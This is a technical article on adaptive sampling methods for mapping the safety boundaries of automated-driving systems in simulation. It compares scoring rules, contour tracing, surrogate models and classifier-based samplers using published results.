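| Straddle (highest) | 0.49 | 0.57 | −0.60 | B |
| Ratio (lowest) | 0.33 | 1.25 | 8.00 | A |
| Bichon (highest) | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.00 | B |
| Ranjan (highest) | 0.26 | 1.26 | 0.00 | B |
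| Lowest plausible value, $m - 1.96s$ (lowest) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.00 | C |

A scores best on the ratio because its label is the most uncertain. A pass-or-fail result would yield about 0.95 bits of information at A and 0.49 at B, but these figures count only what the tester learns about the point itself. B has a large standard deviation because few runs lie nearby, so a run there would improve the predictions over a wider area. Straddle and the contour rules account for this indirectly, through $s$.

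The worst-case rule does not use the threshold. It picks C even though a result of 0.1 or 0.3 s there would leave the map unchanged. C is the right choice for a tester who wants to show the developers the most dangerous example.

Whether A or B is the better choice probably depends on the stage of the search. Early on, there could still be an undiscovered hazardous domain around B. Later, when every part of the space has been sampled reasonably well, few candidates have a standard deviation as large as B's, so the same straddle formula selects points like A.

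### How much exploration 1.96 buys

The factor 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, but a boundary search doesn't require that level. In practice, the factor sets how much the search explores. With a general factor $k$, A scores $0.3k - 0.1$ and B scores $0.8k - 1.0$. The scores are equal at $k = 1.8$, so B scores higher under straddle only because 1.96 is slightly larger than 1.8. A tester who used a 90% interval, with a factor of 1.64, would run A.

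*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the extremes on a function with two peaks. With a factor of 1, the search sampled only where the predicted mean was close to the threshold. With a factor of 10, the threshold had almost no effect, and the search spaced its runs evenly.

Their own method draws a new factor at random before every run. The factor is the square root of a number drawn from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so it averages about 1.25 and exceeds 1.96 in 15% of draws. Negative scores count as zero. In the example, the search would run A about 75% of the time and B about 20%. In the remaining 5%, the factor is so small that all three candidates score zero and tie. Most runs therefore refine the boundary and a few explore, and the tester doesn't have to tune the factor.

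Inatsu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the map. A correctly classified point has an error of zero, and a misclassified one has an error equal to its distance from the threshold. If $r_n$ is the average error over the whole parameter space after $n$ runs, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \leq \sqrt{\frac{C\gamma_n}{n}},$$

where $C$ depends on the measurement noise and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ runs could give about the function. For common kernels $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, so the expected error shrinks towards zero. Unlike the intervals of Gotovos and colleagues, the random factor does not have to grow with the number of runs or candidates, and the result also holds in a continuous space. It still assumes that the tester knows the kernel.

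A low average error is a weak guarantee in safety testing. Missing a hazardous domain that fills one part in 19,000 of the space, with a time to collision 0.5 s below the threshold, adds less than 0.00003 s to the average error.

In experiments, the random factor did at least as well as the other rules on three functions with two parameters and on measurements of a silicon ingot for solar cells. The results with five parameters were more mixed. Random sampling classified better for the first 250 of 500 runs on one function, and for about the first 300 on another, before the random factor caught up. The comparison used a fixed factor of 3 for straddle instead of the original 1.96, so some of the advantage may come from a smaller factor rather than from randomness. Inatsu and colleagues say that the change does not improve performance dramatically over a fixed factor. Its main benefits are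 the proof and having one fewer setting to choose.

### Choosing several points at once

A tester with 30 machines wants 30 points per round. Taking the 30 highest scores works badly because the neighbours of a good candidate usually score well too. Suppose a candidate next to B has the same mean and standard deviation as B, and the model gives their results a correlation of 0.9. Its straddle score is also 0.57, so a simple ranking assigns two machines to almost the same scenario.

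The tester can avoid this problem by updating the variance before the results arrive, since it doesn't depend on them. Once the tester assigns B to a machine, the standard deviation at the neighbouring point falls from 0.8 to $0.8\sqrt{1-0.9^2} = 0.35$. The neighbour's score drops to −0.32, so the second machine gets A. Gotovos and colleagues build a batch this way, updating the standard deviations after each choice and the means only when the results arrive.

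Reliability engineers often use a method called *Kriging believer* (Kriging is another name for Gaussian process prediction). It treats the predicted value at the chosen point as the real result, updates the model and picks the next point. If the kernel and prior mean are held fixed, adding a result equal to the prediction leaves every predicted mean unchanged, so the two methods are equivalent.

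Gotovos and colleagues found that choosing points in batches of 30 was only slightly less accurate than choosing the same number one at a time. Taking the 30 highest-scoring points was clearly worse. They widened the intervals from 3 to 4 standard deviations to allow for outdated means. Yeh tested batches of up to eight on reliability problems. In all four informative comparisons, Kriging believer with a fixed pool met the stopping rule in fewer runs than the best search of the continuous space.

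Batches delay the tester's response to new results, a drawback that an average may not show. If the first of 30 results reveals a new hazardous domain, the other 29 machines are already running scenarios that the tester chose without knowing about it. Smaller batches make sense early in a search, when surprises are most likely.

### Use in driving tests

Engineers have applied Gaussian processes to driving boundaries for some years. Zhong and colleagues list a 2018 study that used Bayesian optimization to find the critical boundaries of an adaptive cruise control system. *Accelerated safety evaluation of automated vehicles using modified Bayesian optimization* (2026) describes well-defined safety boundaries as essential for deploying automated vehicles safely. In *Virtual testing of ADAS in a statistically defined operational design domain*, Mořkovský uses Bayesian optimization both to find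 critical scenarios and to explore the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. Mořkovský tests an automatic emergency brake in the simulator CarMaker, in conditions that go beyond the idealised tests of the European consumer programme Euro NCAP.

Other recent work focuses on simulation time. Osikowicz, McMinn and Xing (2026) note in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian optimization for simulation based autonomous driving systems testing* that a single realistic run can take minutes or hours. Multi-fidelity methods combine fast, simplified simulations with slow, realistic ones. The aim there is to find critical failures, which requires a score that favours points like C. *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation* (2026) examines batch sampling, stratification and the use of expert knowledge for systems that act just before a crash.

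The head-to-head comparisons of boundary rules described above used mathematical functions, structures, a lake, a silicon ingot and internet connections, but no driving software. Driving metrics can jump, and a rule that performs best on smooth functions may not do so where a metric jumps. The results of Bryan and colleagues hint at this, since straddle ranked first on their smooth two-parameter function and second on the one with jumps. For a new driving system, a small trial of two or three rules on a version of the scenario that takes little compute is better evidence than any of these rankings.

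### When the model is overconfident

All of these scores rely on the standard deviation. Suppose the model's standard deviations are half as large as they should be. B's is then 0.4 instead of 0.8, its ratio doubles to 2.5, and its chance of a hazardous result appears to be 0.6% instead of 11%. B's straddle score is −0.22, so the straddle rule selects A. Under the usual stopping rule for the ratio, B no longer needs a run. If a second hazardous domain lies around B, the search won't find it, and the model will give a high probability that the area is safe.

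Bingham and colleagues show how this can happen with a simulator of tidal power in Canada's Bay of Fundy. After 20 runs, the model predicted 123.5 megawatts at a new location, with a standard deviation of 5.67. The simulation returned 159.7, which is 6.4 standard deviations higher and practically impossible if the model was right. The first 20 runs had fallen where the output was fairly flat, so the fitted model was too flat elsewhere. Adding the new run partly corrected this by increasing the model's uncertainty at other locations as well. The correction required a run where the model was wrong, and a boundary search guided by an overconfident model may never make one.

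In *AK-MCS-C2*, Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026) saw the ratio rule fail in this way on a two-parameter function with many separate failure regions. It stopped after 409 runs (the median of 50 repeats) and underestimated the failure probability by 26%. The standard deviation had become so small around the known regions that the rule classified whole undiscovered regions as settled. Bichon's rule, with the same kind of model, came within 1% but took 564 runs.

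Part of that difference comes from when the two searches stop. The search with Bichon's rule ends when no score exceeds 0.001. At a point where the ratio has just reached 2, Bichon's score is $0.38s$, so the search continues unless $s$ is below about 0.003. The 0.001 threshold depends on the metric's units, so a tester who switched from seconds to milliseconds would have to change it. On another problem, with six parameters, Bichon's rule instead stopped too early, after 32 runs, and overestimated the failure probability by 5.5%. The search with the ratio took 118 runs and underestimated it by 1.7%.

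Optimizing the score better does not help and can make the estimates worse. Yeh used several methods to search for the highest-scoring point on systems with multiple failure regions. A gradient-based method that climbs efficiently from several starting points left at least one region badly estimated in 59 of 60 searches, more often than a swarm method, a genetic algorithm or a fixed pool. Across the whole study, 198 searches left a region badly estimated, and all of them underestimated the total failure probability. Most ran out of budget, so the tester has some warning, but 17 met the stopping rule with estimates between 38% and 89% of the true value.

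If a search were overconfident, scores would drop sharply after surprisingly few runs, while large parts of the space were still untested. New results would also fall outside the predicted intervals too often. The tester can check for this by leaving out each completed run in turn, predicting it from the others and counting how many results fall outside their intervals. With 100 runs, about five should fall outside $m \pm 1.96s$. If 20 do, the intervals are too narrow. Because an adaptive search places many of its runs near known boundaries, passing this check is only weak evidence that the intervals are accurate in areas the search has avoided.

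Jaber and colleagues use the errors on left-out runs during the search to set the width of each interval, a technique known as *conformal prediction*. They then run the point whose interval is the widest of those containing the threshold. On the function with many failure regions, both versions of this method came within 1% of the true probability. But on a different function, with four branches, the less cautious version's intervals contained only about 74% of true values, against a target of 90%. Theory guarantees it at least 80%, but only for runs that the search has not chosen adaptively. The more cautious version's intervals contained about 89 to 91%.

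Another remedy is to force some exploration regardless of the scores. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) add a variance term to a rule for enlarging the region confidently identified as above the threshold. They prove that the search keeps exploring in the long run even if the Gaussian process's assumptions are wrong. A tester with a few thousand runs can't rely on a long-run result, so it also makes sense to reserve a fixed share of runs for random points, which give an independent check on the model.

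### When the smoothness setting is wrong

The kernel's length setting $\ell$ can move the predicted boundary without any change in the data. Suppose only the gap varies. A run at 40 m gave a time to collision of 0.4 s and a run at 60 m gave 2.4 s. Before any runs, the tester expected 2.0 s with a standard deviation of 1.0 s. With the exponential kernel from the first section, two settings give these predictions:

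| Length setting | Predicted boundary | Standard deviation there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 46.0 m | 0.29 s |
| 3 m | 41.4 m | 0.78 s |

With the long setting, the prediction follows an almost straight line between the two results. With the short setting, it returns quickly to the expected 2.0 s as the gap moves away from 40 m, so it crosses the threshold much sooner.

If the next run, at 46 m, returns 2.1 s, that is 3.8 standard deviations above the long setting's prediction but only 0.3 above the short setting's. The tester would conclude that the metric changes more abruptly than the long setting allows. One such result could be chance, but when the setting is too long, runs on the predicted boundary tend to keep landing on the same side of the threshold, and the boundary tends to shift noticeably each time the tester refits the model.

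If the setting is too short, the standard deviation returns to almost its full 1.0 s just ten metres from the nearest run. Straddle scores therefore stay high in the gaps between runs, and the search spreads its budget almost evenly, as a grid would. The map may still be right, but it takes far more runs than necessary.

Most software estimates the length setting $\ell$ from the runs, which works well if the metric varies similarly across the whole space. But a single value can't fit both a gradual change and a jump, such as where an emergency brake starts to fire. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, point out that smooth kernels blur such jumps and can put the boundary in the wrong place. They use a support vector machine, a type of classifier, instead. A tester who prefers to keep the Gaussian process can redraw the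 boundary with two or three different kernels. The next runs should go between the resulting curves where they separate, since the choice of kernel hardly matters where they lie close together.

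## Tracing a boundary once a crossing is found

Scoring rules compare candidates from the whole parameter space before every round of runs. Once a search has found a hazardous scenario next to an acceptable one, it can instead follow the boundary between them. The boundary of a hazardous domain has no gaps, so the next piece of it must be nearby.

### Walking round a domain

*Efficient Exploration of Autonomous Driving System Safety Boundaries* adapts contour tracing, an image-processing method that finds the outline of a dark shape on a white background. The tester lays a grid over two parameters and treats each concrete scenario as a cell, which is dark if the car collides and white if it doesn't. Unlike in an image, where the color of every cell is already known, the tester has to run a simulation to find the color of each new cell.

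The walk follows a rule that Ghuneim explains in *Moore-Neighbor Tracing*. From a hazardous cell, it goes back to the acceptable cell it came from. It then checks the eight cells around the hazardous cell in clockwise order until it finds another hazardous one, moves there and repeats. The table shows the walk on a grid of 36 cells. The numbers give the order of the runs, H marks a collision, and empty cells were never run.

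| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | |
| **2** | 7 | 8 | 9 H | 13 H | 15 | |
| **3** | 5 | 6 H | | 17 H | 16 | |
| **4** | 4 | 2 H | 23 H | 19 H | 18 | |
| **5** | 3 | 1 | 22 | 21 | 20 | |
| **6** | | | | | | |

The first two runs found a crossing between B5, which is acceptable, and B4, which is hazardous. Going clockwise round B4 from B5, the tester runs A5, A4 and A3 without a collision, then gets a collision at B3. The walk moves to B3 and continues clockwise round it from A3. A2 and B2 are acceptable and C2 is hazardous, so the walk moves to C2. It continues over the top of the domain and down the right-hand side until it reaches C4 on run 23. The next cells in order are B5 and B4, which already have results, and the loop is complete.

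Returning to the first cell does not always mean the trace is complete. If the domain is only one cell wide there, the walk passes through that cell halfway round, before it has traced the far side. Ghuneim recommends stopping only when the walk re-enters the first cell the same way it did at the start, which here means from B5.

The saving is small on a grid this size but grows quickly with finer grids. Tracing a square domain $k$ cells wide takes about $8k$ runs, half just inside the edge and half just outside, however large the grid is. On a grid of 40 by 40 cells, tracing a domain 20 cells wide takes 160 of 1,600 possible runs, or 10%. On a grid of 100 by 100, tracing a domain that covers the same part of the space takes 4% of the possible runs.

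The Autoware test compared four versions of the method with a full grid on 35 two-parameter spaces from two logical scenarios. The method used less than 11% of the grid's runs, which made the search almost ten times as fast, and few of those runs fell away from the boundary. The traced boundary was as accurate as the grid's, to within the grid's spacing. With cells 2 m apart, the boundary could lie anywhere in the 2 m between a hazardous cell and its acceptable neighbour. A tester who needs more precision can halve that distance with further runs.

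#### Finding the first crossing

The four versions combine two ways of choosing the first scenarios with two ways of searching from them for a crossing. The first scenarios are either random or lie along the boundary of a reference driver, a model of what a careful human could avoid. The search either works outward from its starting cells, nearest first, or subdivides the space by repeated halving.

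Once the tester has one hazardous and one acceptable run, halving takes at most six more runs across a row of 40 cells. Working outward needs only one starting point, but the number of cells grows with the square of the distance. A crossing three cells away can take up to 49 runs, and one ten cells away up to 441. Working outward therefore makes most sense when the starting point is already close to the boundary of the system under test. A reference driver can provide such a point without any runs of that system, because the driver's own boundary comes from a formula.

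How close the system's boundary is to the reference driver's depends on how similarly the two drive. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated oncoming cars that made a U-turn or swerved out of their lane. In some cases Autoware had a crash that the careful reference driver would have avoided by braking, so its boundary lies beyond the reference driver's in places. The reference driver's boundary is still a good place to start looking, unless the hazard comes from a fault with no human equivalent. If a car fails at gaps of 83 to 86 m because it switches sensors there, the reference driver's boundary may be 60 m away.

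#### Why the walk needs two parameters

With two parameters, the boundary is a curve, and a walk that keeps the domain on one side can follow it in only one direction. With three, the boundary is a surface, and no single path covers it. With $d$ parameters, each cell has $3^d - 1$ neighbours to check, so the number rises from 8 with two parameters to 26 with three and 80 with four.

A tester can work around this by fixing the third parameter at a series of values and tracing a curve at each. For the cut-in, with 30 values per parameter and a domain 15 cells wide in every slice, this takes 30 walks of 120 runs each, or 3,600 runs instead of 27,000. Each walk can start from the previous slice's curve. But each additional parameter multiplies the number of slices by 30, so five parameters would take more than three million runs.

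#### What the walk can miss

The walk traces the outer boundary of only one domain. Ghuneim notes in *Contour Tracing Algorithms* that tracing ignores holes in the shape, and finding them takes a separate search. In a driving test, a hole would be a pocket of acceptable scenarios inside a hazardous domain. Marking it as hazardous errs on the side of caution. Missing a second hazardous domain elsewhere is much more serious because the finished map shows it as safe.

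The program in *Moore Neighbor Tracing* (Doria, 2011) traces only the first outline it meets. To trace the others, the user deletes that outline and reruns the program until nothing is left. This is easy in an image because the program can scan all the remaining pixels. In a simulator, scanning the remaining cells would mean running the full grid after all, so the tester can only try more starting points and hope that one leads to the second domain.

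Unrepeatable runs can also misdirect the walk. A chance collision in the middle of a safe area does little harm, since the walk checks the eight cells around it, finds no more collisions and ends with a suspicious domain one cell wide. A chance success in a narrow neck between two wide parts of a domain is worse, because the walk can turn back there and leave the far part unmapped.

### Descending to the boundary on a surrogate

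Wang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles*, do most of their search on a surrogate model, which lets them work with three parameters at once. Their scenario has three cars in a row at the same speed. The first brakes suddenly, and the automated car behind it must slow down without hitting it or being hit from behind. The parameters are the first car's deceleration, the gap in front of the automated car and the cars' shared initial speed. Each parameter takes 40 values, so the grid has 64,000 concrete scenarios. The metric is the lowest time to collision between either pair of neighbouring cars, and a value below 0.01 s counts as a collision.

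#### Where the surrogate gets its runs

Wang and colleagues divide the parameter space into 64 equal regions and make 640 runs per round, spread evenly in the first round. After each round they fit a neural network to all the results and give every region $i$ a weight

$$w_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_i.$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the network's prediction error in the region, and $R_i$ is the difference between the highest and lowest times to collision observed there. Regions with higher weights get more of the next 640 runs, which concentrates sampling where the network is still wrong and where safety changes quickly.

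The weight does not use the threshold, so it can favour the wrong regions. Suppose the network is off by 0.3 s in two regions. The time to collision runs from 0 to 1.5 s in the first, which contains the boundary, and from 3 to 9 s in the second, which is safe throughout. Their weights are 0.9 and 3.15, so the safe region gets 3.5 times as many runs. The range also can't shrink as results come in, whereas the boundary bonus in ITEM fades once the search has bracketed the threshold. In the three-car scenario the slope of the metric was steep near the boundary, which helped, but many safe scenarios had slopes just as steep.

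After four rounds, or 2,560 runs, the network's error was no longer falling noticeably. Wang and colleagues report that this many runs, 4% of the grid, is enough. They chose the number after looking at eight rounds, so a tester who has to decide when to stop without seeing later rounds would probably use somewhat more.

#### Following the slope

The second stage runs no simulations. It starts from 640 random points and moves each one for up to 1,000 steps in the direction that most quickly reduces the network's predicted time to collision. A path crosses the boundary where the prediction drops from above zero to zero. Of three versions of the descent, the fastest was Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks that adapts its step size to each parameter. It cut the search time by about 40% compared with the plain version.

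Wang and colleagues then fit a smooth surface through the crossings, which gives the critical speed as a cubic polynomial of the deceleration and the gap. When they compared it with the simulated results for the whole grid, it correctly marked 97.42% of the collision scenarios and wrongly marked 0.29% of the others as collisions. If a tenth of the 64,000 scenarios were collisions, it would have missed about 165 of them and raised about 167 false alarms.

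These are good results for 4% of the runs, but the system under test was easy to predict. It was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic researchers use to describe how one car follows another:

$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\beta} - \left(\frac{S^*}{S}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The acceleration $a$ depends on the car's speed $v$, its desired speed $v_0$, the gap $S$ and the desired gap $S^*$, which depends on how fast the car is closing in. The constants $a_{\max}$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the response. Braking increases smoothly as the gap shrinks, and the model has no camera that can miss a car or planner that can fail to find a path. A neural network should learn such a formula well from a few thousand examples. It would probably do worse at learning the behavior of software like Autoware.

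The cubic surface also relies on the strong assumption that each combination of deceleration and gap has only one critical speed. If a car failed at both low and high speeds but passed in between, no such surface could describe both boundaries, however many runs the tester made. The descent could find both failure domains, because its starting points cover the whole space, but only if the network had learned both. For a domain that fills one part in 19,000 of the space, 2,560 random runs have only a 13% chance of landing in it even once.

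Descent also needs a metric that varies near the starting point. Time to collision is zero for every collision, so it gives no direction from a point well inside the hazardous domain. A metric that stays constant on the safe side until the car suddenly fails has the same problem.

#### The safety tolerance zone

Wang and colleagues add a margin on the safe side of the boundary, which they call the *safety tolerance zone*. They take one step from each boundary point in the direction of rising time to collision. The step's length depends on how steep the metric is there, and the end points form a second surface. Scenarios between the two surfaces are safe but could become dangerous if conditions changed slightly. A car that enters the zone could warn its passengers or brake early, and a manufacturer can choose how wide to make the zone.

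This margin varies along the boundary differently from the margin a stricter threshold would add. Suppose time to collision rises by 0.5 s per metre of gap at one point on the boundary and by 0.1 s per metre at another. Requiring at least 1 s would add a margin of 2 m at the first point and 10 m at the second. The tolerance zone is instead wider at the first point, where a small error in the gap reduces the time to collision more. This is sensible if the main worry is uncertainty about the parameters, such as a sensor that misjudges distance. But the length of the step is calculated from a slope, so it depends on how the tester scales the parameters. A tester who wants to allow for a sensor error of 1 m would do better to move the boundary by 1 m.

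#### Comparing two driving models

Wang and colleagues also tested a second car-following model, Wiedemann 99, which switches between modes such as "following" and "emergency". With the first car braking at half the acceleration of gravity, Wiedemann 99 was safe in a smaller part of the space than the Intelligent Driver Model. It sometimes stayed in a less urgent mode until both the gap and the speed difference had passed their limits, and by then it was too late to brake. The boundaries led to this cause by showing where one model fails and the other doesn't, whereas a list of collisions would have shown only that both fail.

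### Moving along the edge with a classifier

Betti and colleagues, who study simulations whose output jumps, predict only which side of the threshold a scenario falls on, because the output may never equal the threshold. In one of their examples, a ball rolls over ground with two hollows, centred 1 m and 2 m from the start, and comes to rest in one of them. The output is the ball's final position, and the threshold is the peak between the hollows, at 1.5 m. The ball never stops at 1.5 m, so no combination of parameters produces the threshold value, but a sharp boundary still separates launches that end in the first hollow from launches that end in the second.

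A model that predicts the output itself (a *regression* model) fits a curve across this jump, and where that curve crosses the threshold depends on values unrelated to the boundary's location. In the earlier cut-in example, DNDA drops from 1 to 0.55 at a gap of 47.3 m, so the true boundary is the same for thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6. But a straight line between the runs at 45 m and 60 m crosses 0.9 at 48.3 m and 0.6 at 58.0 m. A *classification* model uses only the labels, which are one hazardous run and one acceptable run for either threshold, so its estimate doesn't change.

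The difference hardly matters with a single parameter, because a few more runs correct either estimate, but with several parameters a Gaussian process has to model an abrupt change along a whole surface.

#### How the sampler travels

The classifier is a support vector machine. It labels each completed run $x_i$ with $y_i = 1$ if the result reached the threshold and $y_i = -1$ if it didn't, and calculates

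$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, e^{-\gamma |x - x_i|^2} + b.$$

The sign of $g$ gives the predicted label, and the estimated boundary lies where $g(x) = 0$. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $b$, while $\gamma$ controls how far each run's influence reaches. Most of the weights are usually zero, so only the runs that help fix the boundary's position contribute to $g$. This makes $g$ and its slope very quick to calculate.

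An obvious next step would be to run the candidates where $g$ is closest to zero. Searches that do this tend to place run after run on the same stretch of the boundary. Betti and colleagues instead define an energy

$$U(x) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,g(x)^2,$$

which is zero on the estimated boundary and rises on both sides of it, like a valley whose floor follows the edge. They then use *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, a sampling method that imitates a marble rolling through this valley. The method gives the marble a random push, follows its path for a while, records where it is and pushes it again. The walls drive the marble back whenever it climbs away from the edge, but nothing slows it along the floor, so it can travel a long way in one go. If it reaches the limit of a parameter range, it bounces back.

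The setting $\beta$ determines how steep the walls are. A high value keeps the samples close to the edge, and a low one lets them spread to either side, which is useful when the first estimate is poor. Betti and colleagues used 50 throughout and found little difference between 10 and 100.

Ten marbles produce 2,000 candidate points per round. The method picks a batch of five or ten that lie far from one another and from all earlier runs. The tester simulates the batch, retrains the classifier and starts again. In a timing test with up to ten parameters, generating the candidates for a whole search of 200 runs took around a minute, which is negligible if a single simulation takes minutes.

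#### Results by test and dimension

Betti and colleagues first compared ways of choosing runs for the same kind of classifier, using curves in two dimensions. On a gently curved boundary, all the adaptive methods eventually classified well. On more sharply curved ones, searches that only stayed near the estimated boundary missed entire stretches, and their largest distance from the true boundary was greater than with random sampling. The marble method came closest to the true boundary overall, but on the most sharply curved one, random sampling did better in the early rounds, when the estimated boundary was still too crude to be worth following.

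The advantage grew with the number of parameters. A simpler alternative draws 2,000 random candidates from the whole space, keeps those near the estimated edge and spreads the batch among them. It did about as well as the marble method with two or three parameters but became unreliable with four or more, probably because few of the candidates landed near the edge. A second alternative moves along the edge in small random steps instead of rolling. It was steadier but clearly slower, since random steps keep doubling back. After 100 steps, a random walk is typically only about ten steps' length from its start.

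The next tests used simulators with abrupt changes and brought in Gaussian processes, including one with the straddle rule. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall like F2 but give them equal weight:

| Test | Parameters | Runs | Gaussian process with straddle | Classifier with the marble method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and two hollows | 3 | 250 | good early on, never reached 0.97 | passed 0.97, about level with the simpler classifier searches |
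| Genetic switch in bacteria | 4 | 250 | never reached 0.95 | the only method to reach 0.99 in more than a negligible share of searches |
| Flood wave after a dam break | 4 | 200 | did not reach an acceptable score | best score for a given number of runs |

Each result comes from 200 repeated searches with different starting runs, or 50 for the dam break, so the results are unlikely to be due to luck. Classifiers clearly did better than regression on these jumps and steep changes. Regression would probably do better on a smooth metric, and Betti and colleagues say it would have been more efficient on their smooth test curves. A classifier gives the same label to a near miss of 0.79 and a comfortable 0.10, so it loses information about how close each run is to the boundary.

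None of these simulators involves driving, but *Active Learning Optimization for Boundary Identification Using Machine Learning-Assisted Method* (2022) had already proposed combining a support vector machine with adaptive sampling for automated-driving simulations. Betti and colleagues assume that a scenario always gives the same result, and leave noisy simulators to later work. In CARLA, repeated runs of the same scenario often give different results, so one wrong label near the boundary could distort the estimated boundary and draw the next batch of samples towards the error.

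### Choosing between the methods

With two parameters, contour tracing is the natural choice. It needs no model, works with any metric that separates collisions from safe runs, and is the only one of these methods with results on full driving software. Slicing extends it to a third parameter with a tolerable amount of extra simulation. With more than three parameters, the tester needs a model to estimate the boundary between runs, and which model to use depends on whether the metric changes gradually or jumps.

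A few runs can show whether the metric changes smoothly or jumps at the boundary. Starting from a hazardous and an acceptable run, the tester halves the distance between them four or five times and watches the metric. If the two results approach the threshold, say from 0.95 and 0.50 to 0.82 and 0.78, the metric has a slope that a surrogate can learn and a descent method can follow. If they stay at 1.00 and 0.55 however close the runs are, a classifier is the better choice. The check is worth repeating at several places, since a metric can change smoothly across one part of the boundary and jump across another.

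All three methods have trouble when there are several separate domains. Betti and colleagues acknowledge that their method refines a domain that the initial runs have already found and has no obvious way to discover another. They began with only 10 to 30 runs. If a domain fills 0.5% of the space, 30 random runs will miss it 86% of the time. The 640 runs in Wang and colleagues' first round would miss it about 4% of the time, which is a good reason to copy their large first round even when using a classifier.

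## Dividing runs between finding hazards and mapping the boundary

A larger first round finds more of the hazardous domains but leaves fewer runs for tracing their edges. Many testers also want a collection of failures for developers to study, so they have to divide their runs among exploration, boundary refinement and hazard collection (gathering failures inside known domains).

Refining the boundary also finds many hazards, because about half of the runs on it turn out hazardous. Exploration finds few, because most of a typical parameter space is safe. Deciding how much to explore is usually harder than deciding how to divide runs between refinement and hazard collection.

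### One run for each aim

Moss and colleagues avoid choosing between the three aims by giving each of them one run per round. Their method, *Bayesian safety validation*, fits a Gaussian process to the pass-or-fail results and passes its predictions through an S-shaped curve, so that each one becomes a probability $h(x)$ that scenario $x$ will fail. With $\sigma(x)$ as the model's uncertainty, $p(x)$ as the operational likelihood and $t$ as the number of the round, the method picks three scenarios:

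- **Exploration** runs the scenario with the highest $\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$.
- **Boundary refinement** runs the scenario with the highest $\big[h(x)(1-h(x)) + 0.1\,\sigma(x)\big]\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$.
- **Hazard collection** draws a scenario at random from the region where $h(x) + 0.1\,\sigma(x)$ is at least 0.5, with a probability proportional to that sum times $p(x)$.

The tester simulates all three, refits the model and starts the next round.

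The boundary score $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the predicted chance of failure, is the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome. It peaks at 0.25 when failure and success are equally likely, and falls to 0.09 when the chance of failure is 10% or 90% and to about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. It ranks scenarios in the same order as the chance of misclassification, and choosing scenarios by that chance kept Bryan and colleagues' search stuck near the first boundary it found. The added $0.1\,\sigma$ pulls the search only weakly towards untested areas.

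The factor $p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$ makes exploration and refinement start with common situations and gradually spread to the whole space. If $\alpha$ is 1 and one scenario is 100 times as likely in real use as another, the factor multiplies its score relative to the other's by 100 in the first round, 10 in the second, 2.5 in the fifth and 1.2 in the thirtieth. Hazard collection keeps the full weighting throughout, so it continues to gather the failures most likely to occur in use.

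### What each rule contributes

Moss and colleagues tested every combination of the three rules on a mathematical problem with two separate square failure regions, one of them in a less likely part of the space. Each search had 90 runs, shared equally between the rules in use, and they repeated it with five random seeds. Map agreement is the share of the space where the model's prediction matches the true result:

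| Rules used | Runs that failed | Error in failure probability | Map agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0.980 |
| Boundary refinement | 41.1% | 93.7% | 0.960 |
| Hazard collection | 70.7% | 21.7% | 0.960 |
| Exploration and refinement | 18.9% | 18.5% | 0.980 |
| Exploration and hazard collection | 31.8% | 10.1% | 0.976 |
| Refinement and hazard collection | 43.6% | 24.8% | 0.965 |
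| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% | 0.978 |

Refinement alone reached an agreement of 0.960, barely better than a map that marked the entire space as safe. Such a map would score about 0.95, because about 5% of evenly spread samples of the same problem fail.

The rule for mapping boundaries produced the worst map, marginally behind hazard collection, because it settled on one of the two regions. Without exploration, the search stayed at an edge as long as it could still locate it slightly more precisely, so its runs covered only a small part of the space (0.056 on a coverage scale from 0 to 1, against 0.233 for exploration). The 94% error in the failure probability suggests that it often missed the more likely region, because missing only the less likely one would probably have changed the estimate much less.

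Every combination that included exploration scored at least 0.976 for map agreement, while the rest scored 0.965 or below. Adding the other two rules to exploration hardly changed the map, but it raised the number of failures found in 90 runs from about 4 to about 27, a large gain for developers.

The smaller differences are hard to interpret. Adding refinement to exploration raised the error in the failure probability from 4.4% to 18.5%, even though map agreement went up slightly. A small mistake in a frequently encountered part of the space can change that estimate a lot, and Moss and colleagues give no spread across the five repeats. The 3.6% error for all three rules is therefore not clearly better than the 4.4% for exploration alone. The table does not show that refinement improves a map, either. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the boundary bonus also left the grid classification almost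 unchanged.

With more runs, the benefit of combining the rules was much clearer. In 999 runs on the same two squares, the full method's map agreement rounded to 1.0, its estimated failure probability was within 1% of the true value, and 48% of its runs failed. A grid, random points and two standard ways of spreading points evenly, each with about the same number of runs, reached an agreement of about 0.99. Their estimated failure probabilities were off by 17% to 27%, and only about 5% of their runs failed. All of these tests had only two parameters. Small domains are much harder to find in a space with six, so using a third of the runs for exploration may be far too little there.

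### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues then applied the full method to their runway detector, using images from the flight simulator X-Plane with glide slopes of 1 to 7 degrees and distances of 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. For the operational likelihood, they assumed that glide slopes vary around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and that the network is needed more often close to the runway.

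The search found several separate failure regions. Of its 999 runs, 571 failed, but the estimated probability of failure in use was only 0.0058. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Drawing 999 runs directly from the assumed operating conditions would have produced about six failures, too few to show the shape of any region.

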